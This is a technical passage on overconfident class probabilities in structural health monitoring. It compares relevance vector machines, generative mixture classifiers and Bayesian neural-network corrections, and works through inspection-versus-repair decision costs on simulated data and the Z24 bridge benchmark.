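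### How the relevance vector machine works

The multiclass relevance vector machine of Hughes and colleagues is closely related to this network. Its score has the same form, and the exponential is called a Gaussian kernel. They chose this kernel because it is flexible and well studied, and they fix γ at 1/D, where D is the number of features.

Training starts with a weight for every labelled point and every class. Each weight has a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with its own width. The algorithm estimates the widths along with the weights. Most of the widths shrink until the weights are practically zero, and the few labelled points that remain are the "relevance vectors". There are two versions of the algorithm. mRVM₁ starts with no points and adds those that improve the fit. It can also drop a point and readmit it later. mRVM₂ starts with all the points and discards those whose weights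 are negligible for every class. In one simulated run, the final classifiers kept eight and five relevance vectors.

To turn the scores into probabilities, the model adds independent standard normal noise to each score. The probability of class k is the probability that its noisy score is the largest:

p(y = k | x) = E[ Πⱼ≠ₖ Φ(u + fₖ(x) − fⱼ(x)) ].

Here u is a standard normal variable, E is the average over u, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For two classes this simplifies to Φ((f₁ − f₂)/√2), an S-shaped curve much like the one in logistic regression.

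Far from all the relevance vectors, every kernel value goes to zero, so every score does too. The formula becomes E[Φ(u)^(K−1)]. Since Φ(u) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, this average is the integral of t^(K−1) from 0 to 1, which is 1/K. With the four health states in the bridge data, each state gets a probability of 25%.

In the running example, suppose training keeps one relevance vector at 0 for "undamaged" and one at 3 for "damaged", with weights that give a score difference of 4 at each centre. The probability of "damaged" at x = 3 is then Φ(4/√2), or 99.8%. At x = 10 the larger kernel value is exp(−49), about 5 × 10⁻²², so the classifier gives each state a probability of 50%. The Gaussian and Student-t classifiers were both nearly certain about this measurement but gave it opposite labels.

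### Differences and ratios

The shape of a bump cannot explain this result by itself, because one can build a generative classifier out of the same bumps. Put a Gaussian bump on every labelled point and treat the total for each class as its density p(x|y). Statisticians call this a kernel density estimate. With one point per class, at 0 and at 3, and equal class proportions, Bayes' rule gives odds at x = 10 of

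exp(−49) / exp(−100) = exp(51),

which is certainty for all practical purposes. The relevance vector machine works with the same two numbers, but it multiplies them by weights and subtracts them. The difference is about 2 × 10⁻²¹, which is no evidence for either state.

A generative classifier's scores are constrained far from the training data because each density must have a total probability of 1. Any bell-shaped density therefore falls to zero there, and its logarithm goes to minus infinity. The log-odds are a difference between two such logarithms, so they stay moderate only if both fall by nearly the same amount, as with Student-t distributions that have equal label counts and equal scales. The scores in a discriminative classifier don't have to describe a density, so an engineer can choose functions that go to zero far from the data. This advantage of modelling p(y|x) directly depends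 on the choice of function. For example, a relevance vector machine with a linear kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = xᵀxᵢ, has linear scores and approaches certainty just as logistic regression does.

Fading bumps are not enough either if the formula contains a constant term. Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, introduced the two-class version with a score of

y(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + w₀

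and a class probability of 1/(1 + exp(−y)). Far from the data, with a Gaussian kernel, the sum vanishes and w₀ remains. Training may shrink w₀ to zero like any other weight. But if w₀ settled at ln(39/3), to match the label counts in the running example, the classifier would give "damaged" a probability of 93% for every distant measurement. The Student-t classifier errs in the opposite direction. The multiclass version that Hughes and colleagues use has no such term, which is why its limit is exactly 1/K.

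The support vector machine, an older and more widely used relative, also has a constant term. Its scores are not probabilities, so users commonly convert them by fitting an S-shaped curve, which adds another constant. Tipping argues that the resulting probabilities are unreliable.

Other discriminative classifiers give different probabilities far from the training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the closest labelled points, which at x = 10 in the example would all be "damaged". A decision tree gives every distant measurement the probability of its outermost branch, and neither method gives a probability near 50% there except by chance.

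### Moderate distances and the choice of units

The limit of 1/K gives little information about measurements that are only somewhat unusual, where the result depends on the kernel's width relative to the spacing of the data.

In the running example, γ = 1 makes the bumps rather narrow, so at x = 5 the relevance vector machine assigns "damaged" a probability of only 52%. The correct probability is 99.997%. This point is two standard deviations from the damaged centre, and about 2% of damaged measurements lie at or beyond it. Training on real data might well keep another relevance vector nearby, which would correct the error. With only a few labels it might not, and the classifier would then be far too uncertain about ordinary damage.

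Kernels can also be too wide. The rule γ = 1/D does not depend on a feature's units. Suppose the engineer switches to units ten times larger, so the two centres lie at 0 and 0.3 and the spread is 0.1. The bumps now overlap almost completely, and the weights must be about 46 instead of 4 to separate the states as well as before. The table below gives the probability of "damaged" for both choices of units, with x always in the original units.

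| Measurement x | Logistic regression | Relevance vector machine, original units | Relevance vector machine, larger units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 99.997% | 52% | over 99.9999% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 50% | over 99.9999% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 50% | 89% |
| 30 | over 99.9999% | 50% | 51% |

In the larger units, the relevance vector machine is as overconfident at x = 10 as logistic regression. Its confidence rises beyond the data before it falls, and is still 89% at x = 20. It does eventually approach 50%, but too far from the data to help with a measurement at x = 10.

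Standardising each feature to unit variance, a routine first step in machine learning, would bring the prediction at x = 10 back to 50% in this example. It doesn't always make the kernel width suitable, because the right width depends on how close together the health states lie as well as on the overall spread. Low confidence on outlying bridge measurements therefore shows that the kernel width suited those data, and an engineer would need to check the width again on another structure.

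### The shrinking variance of relevance vector machines

Hughes and colleagues chose the relevance vector machine partly for its robust handling of uncertainty. Earlier work had criticised it on exactly this point. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, studied the version for regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Write φ(x) for the row of kernel values at x, Σ for the covariance of the uncertain weights and σ² for the noise in the data. The variance of a prediction is then

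v(x) = σ² + φ(x) Σ φ(x)ᵀ.

The second term is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the weights. Far from the relevance vectors, the kernel values approach zero, and so does this term. The model then predicts zero with only the noise as its margin of error, so it is most certain where it has no data. Tipping had already advised care with the error bars, because the prior over functions depends on where the training points lie.

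Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela repaired the relevance vector machine by adding one more basis function at prediction time, centred on the new input, with a weight that is uncertain in advance. The predictive variance then grows with distance from the data. On a house-price dataset, the repair reduced a standard measure of how poorly the predicted distributions fit new cases from 0.469 to 0.408. A Gaussian process, a related model that is not sparse, scored 0.219. The repaired model must keep the whole training set, so it loses the sparsity that made the original attractive.

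The same algebra applies to classification, but the result is much less harmful. A score of zero is a definite prediction in regression, but in a classifier, scores of zero for every class mean equal class probabilities. The repair would not change the limit. Far from the data, the extra weight is as likely to favour one class as the other, so its average effect on the class probabilities is zero.

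The criticism still affects what the 50% at x = 10 means. Hughes and colleagues calculate it from a single best estimate of the weights, not by averaging over many plausible classifiers that disagree there, and almost any other weights would also give 50%. The uncertainty due to the weights is smallest far from the training data, so an engineer could not use it to tell an unfamiliar measurement from one where two well-known states overlap.

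At moderate distances, averaging over the weights could reduce overconfidence. For two classes, the averaged probability is Φ(m/√(2 + s²)), where m is the average score difference and s² is its variance. In the larger units of the example, the near-certainty at x = 10 depends on two weights of about 46, so any serious uncertainty about those weights would lower it.

### Bayesian corrections to neural networks

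The same kind of averaging can limit the confidence of ReLU networks. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the fitted weights with a Gaussian distribution around them. For two classes, the averaged class probability is then approximately 1/(1 + exp(−z)), with

z(x) = m(x) / √(1 + (π/8) s²(x)),

where m is the log-odds from the fitted weights and s² is the variance of the log-odds under the distribution. Far from the data m grows in proportion to distance, and so does s. Their ratio therefore settles at a constant, and confidence stops short of 1.

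They prove this both for a distribution over all the weights and for one over only the last layer's weights, which takes much less computation. The guarantee is weaker than the title suggests. It keeps confidence below a limit that is less than 1 but may be far above one half, and the proof covers only two classes.

Logistic regression is the simplest case. If the slope in the running example has an average of 3, confidence in the limit is 83% with a standard deviation of 3 and 99.2% with a standard deviation of 1. Each new label makes the slope more certain and so raises this limit, even if all the labels come from the same familiar conditions. A Bayesian Gaussian classifier with a pooled covariance has a similar limit, so generative models can have this protection too.

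Kristiadi and colleagues mostly obtained the distribution with a Laplace approximation, which fits the network as usual and then measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. They tested it on pairs of easily confused image classes, using noise images scaled up a hundredfold as the outlying inputs. Average confidence on the noise fell from between 98.8% and 100% to between 51% and 68%. It also fell on ordinary test images, from between 94% and 100% to between 67% and 81%. Lower confidence on familiar measurements could lead a bridge owner to pay for inspections that a better classifier would have avoided.

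With more than two classes, the results were less consistent. On noise scaled up two thousandfold, the last-layer method gave an average confidence of 17% for a classifier trained on ten classes of photographs, where equal probabilities would be 10%. For one trained on ten classes of handwritten digits, confidence was still 99.9%. An approximation over all the layers, which takes more computation, reduced that to 56%. The spread of the prior also has to be set, and it was chosen to give high confidence on ordinary images and low confidence on noise. An engineer using the method would likewise need some data to stand in for future unfamiliar measurements.

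In the follow-up paper *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the remaining confidence to how fast the variance grows. With finitely many features, s² grows with the square of the distance, so s grows at the same rate as the log-odds. They add infinitely many ReLU features in the form of a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The ratio m/s then falls towards zero, and the class probabilities become equal in the limit. They report that the addition works on already trained networks and leaves predictions near the data unaffected.

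Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs remains an active research problem. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes it as an obstacle to using deep learning where safety matters, and proposes a network that assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single ones. Such a network could assign most of its belief to "undamaged or damaged" without dividing it between the two, which would distinguish a lack of data from evenly balanced evidence. The thesis reports that the network detects out-of-distribution images better than traditional approaches do.

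## Decision analysis: from a confident label to a missed inspection or needless downtime

At the unfamiliar measurement x = 10 in the running example, the Student-t classifier gives "undamaged" a probability of 99.7%, the Gaussian classifier gives "damaged" a probability of almost 100%, and a relevance vector machine with a suitable kernel gives each state 50%. The financial effect of these differences on the owner depends on the costs of repairs, inspections and failures. Hughes and colleagues published a full set of these costs for their simulated structure, so anyone can work out the decision by hand.

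### One decision in numbers

The simulated structure can be undamaged or have minor, significant or critical damage, where critical means total failure. At each time step, the owner either does nothing or orders a repair. The utility is 10 if the structure has no damage or minor damage at the next step, 5 if the damage is significant and −75 if it is critical. A repair costs 30 and an inspection costs 7.

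If the owner does nothing, the structure stays in its current state or gets worse. An undamaged structure stays undamaged with probability 0.8, develops minor damage with probability 0.18, develops significant damage with probability 0.015 and fails with probability 0.005. Minor damage stays minor with probability 0.8, becomes significant with probability 0.15 and becomes critical with probability 0.05. Significant damage becomes critical with probability 0.2. A repair makes a damaged structure undamaged with probability 0.99 and otherwise changes nothing.

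For an undamaged structure, the expected utility of doing nothing is therefore

0.8 × 10 + 0.18 × 10 + 0.015 × 5 + 0.005 × (−75) = 9.5.

For a critically damaged one, the expected utility of a repair is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−75) − 30 = −20.85.

The same sums for every state give this table:

| State now | Do nothing | Repair | Better action | Loss from choosing the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
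| Undamaged | 9.5 | −20 | do nothing | 29.5 |
| Minor damage | 5 | −20 | do nothing | 25 |
| Significant damage | −11 | −20.05 | do nothing | 9.05 |
| Critical damage | −75 | −20.85 | repair | 54.15 |

Repair is worthwhile only when the damage is critical. If the owner knows the damage is significant, leaving it is still the better choice, despite a 20% chance of total failure by the next step. This odd result arises because the analysis covers only one step ahead.

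### When an inspection is worth its price

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) has a simple form here. It is the expected loss, worked out from the last column, when the owner makes the best choice without knowing the state:

EVPI = min(54.15 p₄, 29.5 p₁ + 25 p₂ + 9.05 p₃),

where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of the four states, from undamaged to critical. The term 54.15 p₄ is the expected loss from doing nothing, and the sum of the other three terms is the expected loss from a repair.

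If "damaged" in the running example means critical damage, with probability p, the EVPI becomes the smaller of 54.15p and 29.5(1 − p). It exceeds the inspection's price of 7 only if p is between 7/54.15 = 0.13 and 1 − 7/29.5 = 0.76. Outside this range the owner skips the inspection, doing nothing if p is lower and repairing if p is higher. The EVPI is highest at p = 0.35, where it reaches 19.1.

| Classifier at x = 10 | Probability of critical damage | EVPI | Result |
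|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 and 39 labels | 0.3% | 0.16 | no inspection, no repair |
| Gaussian, shared spread | over 99.9999% | almost 0 | repair without inspection |
| Relevance vector machine, original units | 50% | 14.75 | inspection |
| Relevance vector machine, larger units | over 99.9999% | almost 0 | repair without inspection |

If a relevance vector machine covers all four states, it assigns each a probability of 25% for inputs far from the data. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is then 13.5, which is still enough to justify an inspection.

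A probability of 88% for "undamaged" or 77% for "damaged" is enough to prevent an inspection, even though neither is close to certainty. Overconfidence therefore does harm by moving a probability across an edge of the band. In the earlier naive Bayes example, one frequency gave damage a probability of 75%, and four copies of that frequency raised it to 98.8%. The EVPI is 7.4 at 75%, so the owner inspects, but only 0.4 at 98.8%, so the owner repairs straight away.

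The costs also help explain the sampling bias in the simulation. When the damage could be either significant or critical, an inspection is worth at most 7.75, and it is worth more than 7 only if the probability of critical damage is between 13% and 23%, which leaves a 77% to 87% probability of significant damage. If these probabilities are accurate, inspectors will find significant damage about four times in five, which fits this state's peak share of around 80% of the labels.

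### What the two errors cost

If the structure is critically damaged but the owner trusts the 99.7% probability of "undamaged" and does nothing, the expected utility is −75 instead of −20.85, a loss of 54.15. An inspection followed by a repair would have given −27.85. If the structure is sound but the owner trusts a near-certain "damaged" and repairs it, the expected utility is −20 instead of 9.5, a loss of 29.5.

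The needless repair costs 30 and gains 0.5 by preventing deterioration for one step, a net loss of 29.5. The missed repair saves 30 but gives up an improvement of 84.15 in the expected utility of the next state, a net loss of 54.15. With these figures, the missed repair loses less than twice as much as the needless one.

For the real bridge in their study, Hughes and colleagues chose costs that make the losses from the two errors much more unequal. The utilities are 10 for either undamaged state, −50 for incipient damage and −1,000 for advanced damage, while a repair costs 100 and an inspection 30. Leaving advanced damage alone then loses about 900, and repairing an undamaged bridge loses about 94. If the bridge is either undamaged or in the advanced damage state, an inspection is worthwhile when the probability of advanced damage is between 0.03 and 0.68. Overconfidence can still prevent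 an inspection, because a 99.7% probability of "undamaged" gives an EVPI of 2.7, which is less than the inspection cost of 30.

Some classification errors do little harm. Hughes, Poole and colleagues (2023), in *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM*, give the example of confusing two undamaged states that differ only in temperature. They write that confusing damaged with undamaged leads at best to an unnecessary action and at worst to a missed intervention and a catastrophic failure. Decision accuracy, the main measure in the 2022 comparison, is the share of decisions that match those of someone who knows the true state, so a missed repair counts the same as a needless one.

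### Why overconfidence prevents its own correction

Overconfident class probabilities can make the EVPI far too low. At x = 10, the value of an inspection calculated from the Student-t classifier's probabilities is 0.16. If half of all such measurements came from critically damaged structures, an inspection would be worth 27 to an owner who would otherwise do nothing, which is about 170 times the calculated value.

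Without an inspection, the basic Gaussian mixture classifier gets no new label, so if nothing else changes, it gives the hundredth measurement at x = 10 the same 99.7% as the first. If a single inspection found critical damage, the new label would move the damaged state's centre from 3 to about 3.2 and widen its scale from 1 to about 1.5, taking κ₀ = 1 as before. The probability of "damaged" at x = 10 would rise from 0.3% to 78%, and the owner would repair the structure the next time this measurement appeared.

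Labels from other inspections don't necessarily help. Suppose engineers add 21 "damaged" labels from familiar measurements near x = 3, without changing the centre or scale of the damaged distribution. The distribution's tail becomes thinner, and the probability of "undamaged" at x = 10 rises from 99.7% to 99.94%.

A needless repair is probably easier to correct than a mistaken decision to do nothing, which sends nobody to the structure. A repair crew would likely notice that there was nothing to repair. The published algorithm adds a label only after an inspection, but the owner could add the crew's finding by hand.

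The EVPI also excludes a label's value to later decisions. An inspection that costs 7 and has an EVPI of 0.16 could still be worthwhile if the label prevented a loss of 54 the next time the same measurement appeared.

One way to avoid the problem is to estimate a classifier's reliability from something other than its own confidence. The 2023 framework does this for a related decision, whether to borrow labelled data from similar structures. It proposes predicting the resulting classifier's performance from the similarity between the structures, using trial transfers between structures whose labels are known. Unlike the EVPI, the predicted benefit can be negative if the structures differ too much. This requires labelled data from more than one other structure, which few bridge owners have.

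### When low confidence does not help

A very uncertain classifier doesn't always trigger an inspection. If it assigns equal probability to undamaged, minor damage and significant damage, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is zero, because doing nothing is best in all three states. If it assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to the four states, the EVPI is 5.4, which is less than an inspection costs.

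At some other repair costs, an inspection would never be worthwhile, whatever the class probabilities. If a repair cost more than 84.15, doing nothing would be best in every state. This could happen with a structure already due for demolition. If a repair cost less than 0.5, repairing would always be best.

An inspection may also be too expensive. At a price of 15, neither the 50% limit for two states nor the 25% limit for four would justify one, and above 19.1 no probabilities would. The owner would then have to act on the equal probabilities alone. The better action is to repair with two states but to do nothing with all four. The choice would thus depend on how many health states the engineer had listed rather than on the measurement.

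When low confidence does trigger inspections, it can trigger too many. A classifier that gives every outlying input a probability of 50% leads to an inspection every time. With two states, this is the best policy only if between 13% and 76% of such measurements come from critically damaged structures. If the true share were 5%, because most strange measurements came from frost or loose sensors, inspecting every time would give an average utility of 1.0, compared with 5.3 for doing nothing. The labels from these inspections might make up some of the difference by improving later decisions. But an owner who kept paying for inspections that found nothing might reasonably stop ordering them.

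### Fallible inspections

Hughes and colleagues write that an additional model could represent errors in inspections, but they do not include one.

Suppose the inspector finds 80% of critical damage and never raises a false alarm. At a 50% probability of critical damage, the value of an inspection falls from 14.75 to 9.3, which still exceeds its cost of 7. If the inspector missed 30% of critical damage, the value would be less than the cost. The range of probabilities at which inspection is worthwhile also shrinks, from 13–76% to 16–56%. At a 60% probability, a perfect inspection would be worth 11.8, but this one is worth only 5.3, less than it costs, so the owner does better to repair immediately.

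Inspections can also produce wrong labels. If an inspector overlooks the damage behind a measurement at x = 10, the classifier gains an "undamaged" label there. The odds in favour of "undamaged" at that point rise from about 360 to 1 to about 80,000 to 1, which makes another inspection even less likely. Each time an engineer misses a hidden defect, the classifier could therefore become more confident in the wrong label.

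Even a correct label can mislead the classifier. If a loose sensor caused the measurement and the bridge is sound, the inspector correctly reports "undamaged", which has the same effect on the odds. The classifier then treats readings near 10 as typical of a healthy bridge. To prevent this, the engineer would need to discard the measurement or add a separate class for sensor faults.

### Planning more than one step ahead

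The results change considerably if the owner plans for two steps and the true state becomes known before the second decision. For significant damage, the expected utility over both steps is −24.0 for doing nothing now and −10.8 for repairing now, so early repair becomes the better choice. Inspection can also become worthwhile where it previously had no value. With a 60% probability of significant damage and a 40% probability of no damage, for example, the EVPI rises from 0 to 7.9.

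Errors also lead to larger losses over two steps. Missing critical damage once results in a loss of 84, compared with 54 in the one-step analysis, even if the owner repairs the damage at the next step. If the classifier repeats the error and the owner does nothing both times, the loss is 138. The one-step figures therefore understate the harm from an error that prevents its own correction.

Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, plan over a longer series of steps. At each one, the manager either keeps the bridge open or issues a warning and closes it. The lowest expected cost from that point on is

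V(b) = min{ C_w(b), C_n(b) + γ(1 − q) E[V(b′)] }.

Here b is the current belief about the damage, a probability distribution, and b′ is the belief after the next data arrive. C_w is the expected cost of a warning, C_n is the expected cost of staying open for one more step, and q is the probability of failure during that step. The discount factor γ gives less weight to later costs. The term with V(b′) covers what happens after the next step, including the option to close the bridge later with more information.

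This equation is too hard to solve exactly, so Li and colleagues simulate many possible futures and choose the warning threshold with the lowest average cost. The threshold applies to the predicted probability of failure over a set period, and they recalculate it whenever new data arrive.

They tested the method on records from a Swedish steel bridge on which a truss member had cracked. The expected cost was €1.287 million with the recalculated threshold and €3.31 million with a fixed one. However, they used the next five recorded sets of data instead of forecasts. They acknowledge that a manager would not have had these data at the time, so the saving doesn't show how well the method would have worked in practice.

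A test on a cable-stayed bridge in China used forecasts. The method issued a warning for one cable in month 53, and a manual inspection found broken wires in the sixth year of data. It issued no warning for a sound cable on the same bridge. The result is encouraging, but the comparison involves only two cables.

Planning ahead does not remove overconfidence. Li and colleagues represent the average stress range, the typical size of the stress cycles that cause fatigue, by a Gaussian belief with variance ε². After N new stress cycles, each with variance σ², the variance of the belief becomes

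σ²ε² / (σ² + Nε²).

The measured stresses do not appear in this formula, so a very unexpected set of readings reduces the uncertainty as much as an ordinary one. Li and colleagues point out this limitation and add that correlated stress cycles can also make the belief overconfident. For future work, they suggest giving recent data more weight or letting anomalous data increase the uncertainty. Their model tracks crack growth and doesn't classify health states, so this kind of overconfidence is not confined to generative classifiers.

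### Setting the costs

All these decisions depend on costs that are difficult to set. Hughes and colleagues call the choice of utilities non-trivial and describe their own as only somewhat representative of real structures. In the bridge example, halving the loss from advanced damage raises the lower edge of the inspection band from 3% to 7%.

The deterioration probabilities for the bridge are also illustrative. The data contain 3,932 measurements over twelve months, or about one every two hours. The model gives an undamaged bridge a 0.5% chance of going straight to advanced damage between one measurement and the next, which would happen about once every 19 days. No real bridge deteriorates this fast, but the effect on inspections is small, since removing deterioration entirely moves the upper edge of the band only from 0.68 to 0.70.

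Li and colleagues price rebuilding, deaths, extra driving and lost time in euros, and warn that the resulting thresholds depend on these prices. For the Chinese bridge, if the table's unexplained entry of 100 is the number of deaths, the listed values imply about €263 million for rebuilding and deaths. A closure of 365 days, the length they assume, would cost another €468 million in detours. In a one-step comparison, closing the bridge would be worthwhile only if the probability of failure exceeded 64%. If engineers could check the bridge and reopen it within a week, the detours would cost about €9 million, and closure would be worthwhile at a probability of just over 1%.

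The discount factor of 0.9 also matters. With monthly decisions, it gives a collapse one year away only 28% of the weight of a collapse today, which favours keeping the bridge open. An engineer could easily overlook this setting among the others.

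## Simulation and bridge data: the direct comparison

The calculations so far used a given set of labels. In practice, a classifier's probabilities determine when an engineer inspects the structure, and so affect which labels the classifier gets. Hughes and colleagues therefore trained each classifier over a whole monitoring campaign, once on simulated data and once on measurements from a Swiss bridge, and compared the resulting inspections and decisions. On both datasets, the relevance vector machine led to better decisions than the Gaussian mixture classifier, with fewer inspections. The experiments are good evidence about sampling bias but weak evidence about outlying inputs.

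### The simulated structure

The simulated data have two features and the same four health states as the decision analysis, from undamaged to critical damage. Hughes and colleagues began with 1,997 points, fitted a distribution to them and drew another 2,000 points from it five times, for a total of 11,997. The points run in time order from undamaged to critical six times, as though the owner repaired the structure after each failure. The data are Gaussian and the states are fairly easy to separate, so the simulation should suit a Gaussian mixture classifier.

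They repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each classifier. Each time, they split the data at random into a training half and a test half, and gave the classifier labels for 12 points, about 0.2% of the training half. They then presented the remaining training points in order, obtained a label whenever the EVPI rule required one, and retrained the classifier after each new label. They measured its decision accuracy on the test half as the labels accumulated.

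Twelve labels are very few for four states. If they were drawn purely at random, about one run in eight began with at least one state missing from the labels.

With risk-based labelling, the Gaussian mixture classifier's decision accuracy rose quickly and then slowly fell, though Hughes and colleagues describe the fall as small. With the same number of randomly chosen labels, accuracy rose more slowly but did not fall, and it eventually overtook the risk-based version. In the group's earlier experiment, which used only the original 1,997 points, the fall began after 28 labels.

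The f₁ score measures how well the classifier identified the states. For each state, it combines precision (the share of the classifier's predictions of that state that are correct) with recall (the share of that state's measurements that the classifier identifies correctly). The score levelled off lower with risk-based labels than with random ones, as one would expect when significant damage receives up to 80% of the labels but makes up only a quarter of the data.

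### Why the decisions got worse

Hughes and colleagues describe three effects of this imbalance on the Gaussian mixture classifier.

Most of the labels come from the region where significant and critical damage overlap, so the estimated centres of those two states move towards each other. This narrows the region where the classifier is unsure, and Hughes and colleagues attribute the rapid early improvement to this effect.

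The estimated class proportions also become wrong. The paper gives this as the likely cause of the later decline, because it leads to misclassification near the boundaries between states. The states with the fewest labels also gain probability far from the data, in the tails of the Student-t distributions. The paper describes this as an additional effect that is "not immediately obvious" from the simulation.

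So the paper's explanation of the decline doesn't involve outlying inputs. Suppose the four damage states are equally common in reality, but significant damage has 80% of the labels and the other three states share the rest equally. The classifier then multiplies the odds of significant against critical damage by 12. This makes it overconfident about a measurement that lies midway between these two familiar clusters and fits both equally well, because it gives critical damage a probability of 8% instead of 50%. With only these two states in question, 8% is too low to justify an inspection, so the owner does nothing, whereas an accurate classifier would have led to a repair.

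It is less clear that wrong proportions explain the fall in decision accuracy. To see why, place the centres of significant and critical damage three standard deviations apart, as in the running example, make the two states equally common and leave out inspections. With the costs from the simulation, the results are:

| | True proportions | Proportions skewed 12 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical damage left unrepaired | 1.8% | 10% |
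| Significant damage repaired needlessly | 18% | 4% |
| Decision accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Average loss per decision | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Decision accuracy goes up here while the average loss more than doubles, because all wrong decisions lower accuracy equally, but the loss from a missed repair is six times the loss from a needless repair of significant damage. Skewed proportions can therefore do serious harm without lowering decision accuracy. They also may not have caused the decline that Hughes and colleagues observed. Running the same classifier with its proportions fixed at 25% would have tested their explanation, but they did not report such a run.

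### Relevance vector machines on the simulated data

Both versions of the relevance vector machine led to fewer inspections than the Gaussian mixture classifier, and the number varied less from run to run. Their decision accuracy levelled off sooner and at a slightly higher value, and did not decline afterwards. Their f₁ scores were also better.

The two versions differed mainly at the start. In the run that Hughes and colleagues illustrate, mRVM₁, which starts with no points, could not separate the states with so few labels, and its EVPI was nearly the same everywhere. Decisions made with mRVM₂, which starts with all the points, were good almost immediately.

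The relevance vector machines' labels still showed sampling bias, with significant damage making up about 60% of them. But the classifier keeps only a few labelled points, and the imbalance among those was smaller. In the illustrated runs, significant damage accounted for four of the eight points that mRVM₁ kept and two of the five that mRVM₂ kept. Hughes and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to this sparsity and partly to the discriminative classifier making no assumption about the distribution of the data.

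The experiment can't separate those two explanations. A discriminative classifier that used every label, such as ordinary logistic regression, would have helped, but the experiment's only discriminative classifiers were relevance vector machines. A smaller problem is that the relevance vector machines triggered fewer label requests, so they had less opportunity to show a decline that appeared only late in the process for the Gaussian mixture classifier.

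### The Z24 bridge

The Z24 was a concrete highway bridge near Solothurn, Switzerland. Before its demolition, the SIMCES research project kept sensors on it for twelve months to create a benchmark dataset and show that engineers could monitor a structure through its vibrations. The sensors recorded acceleration at several points, along with air temperature, deck temperature and wind speed. Towards the end, the researchers deliberately damaged the bridge in stages.

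The damage begins at measurement 3,476 of 3,932, so 457 measurements, or 12%, come from the damaged bridge. Between about measurements 1,200 and 1,500, the weather was very cold and the frequencies rose, probably because the deck stiffened. This is an example of a harmless unfamiliar condition.

The four classes are normal, cold, incipient damage and advanced damage. Their labels are less certain than those in the simulation. Hughes and colleagues divided the damaged measurements into an earlier and a later half, on the reasonable assumption that the damage grew throughout. In the group's earlier work, an outlier-detection algorithm had separated the cold measurements from the normal ones. The data are also harder to classify than the simulated data because they aren't Gaussian, the normal and cold classes overlap heavily, and some damaged measurements look like undamaged ones.

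About 0.3% of the training half, or six measurements, had labels at the start. If the draw was purely random, almost half the runs began with no examples of damage, and about 70% with none of advanced damage.

The Gaussian mixture classifier behaved much as it had in the simulation. Its decision accuracy improved faster when labels were chosen by risk than when they were chosen at random, then declined gradually. The relevance vector machines made better decisions with fewer inspections, and their accuracy did not decline, although mRVM₁ again started very badly. The actual accuracy figures matter when comparing these results, because a policy of never repairing the bridge would be right 88% of the time.

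The decline may have a different cause on the bridge. In the simulation, the labels became less representative as they accumulated. On the bridge, the decline coincided with a growing share of "normal" labels. Most of the real measurements are normal, so the class proportions may have been moving towards the truth, which makes wrong proportions a less natural explanation. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the extra labels changed the shape or position of the normal cluster in a way that made decisions worse.

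*Improving decision-making via risk-based active learning* (Hughes, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) is a shorter conference paper that reports the same bridge comparison. Hughes also concludes in his thesis that discriminative classifiers "performed strongly across the board". These publications come from one research group and use the same datasets, so they are not independent replications.

One row of the bridge's deterioration table needs correcting. For an undamaged bridge in cold weather, the printed probabilities of being normal, cold, slightly damaged or badly damaged at the next step are 0.43, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 1.18 instead of 1. The last two should probably be 0.015 and 0.005. Those are the values printed for a bridge at normal temperature, and they make the row add up to 1.

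If the experiments used the printed values, they overstated the risk of doing nothing in cold weather. Doing nothing would still be the best action, so the definition of a correct decision would not change, but the number of inspections might. The owner inspects the bridge when the probability of damage falls within a certain band, and repairs it without inspection above that band. For a classifier that splits its probability between "cold" and "advanced damage", using the printed values without rescaling would lower the band's upper edge from 68% to 29%.

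### Better decisions from a worse classifier

On the bridge data, the relevance vector machines led to better decisions than the Gaussian mixture classifier, even though they were worse at identifying the state of the bridge. Their f₁ scores were lower, levelling off at about 0.6.

Hughes and colleagues explain that the relevance vector machines rarely triggered requests for labels during advanced damage and so did poorly at distinguishing it from incipient damage. They chose costs under which the owner should repair the bridge in either case, so confusing the two states adds no cost and an inspection to tell them apart has no value.

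A simple calculation shows that this could account for almost the whole result. A classifier that identifies both undamaged states perfectly but calls all damage incipient would have f₁ scores of 1 for the normal and cold states. It would find every case of incipient damage, but only half of its incipient labels would be correct, so its score for that state would be 0.67. Its score for advanced damage would be 0. The average over the four states would be 0.67, even though the classifier would label 94% of the measurements correctly and every decision would be right. Hughes and colleagues don't state how they averaged the scores, but weighting each state equally would fit a plateau near 0.6.

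The Gaussian mixture classifier also obtained few labels during advanced damage, yet it scored higher. Its heavy tails may have helped, because they make a state with very few labels more probable far from the other states, and advanced damage lies at one end of this dataset. If so, the property that can make the classifier overconfident about data from a faulty sensor also helped it recognise damage for which it had few labels. This is speculative, because the papers do not give the scores for each state.

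The relevance vector machine's advantage depends on the owner having only two options. With a third option, such as closing the bridge immediately, incipient and advanced damage would probably call for different actions, and confusing them could be very expensive. The third option would also make an inspection worth more, so the classifier might trigger inspections that provide the labels it lacked.

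### Learning from unlabelled measurements

Sampling bias affects only the labelled measurements, so Hughes and colleagues also tried keeping the Gaussian mixture classifier and correcting it with unlabelled data, which is known as semi-supervised learning.

One of their methods is expectation-maximisation. The classifier gives each unlabelled measurement fractional labels, such as 0.8 undamaged and 0.2 minor damage. It then refits its distributions to all the data and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

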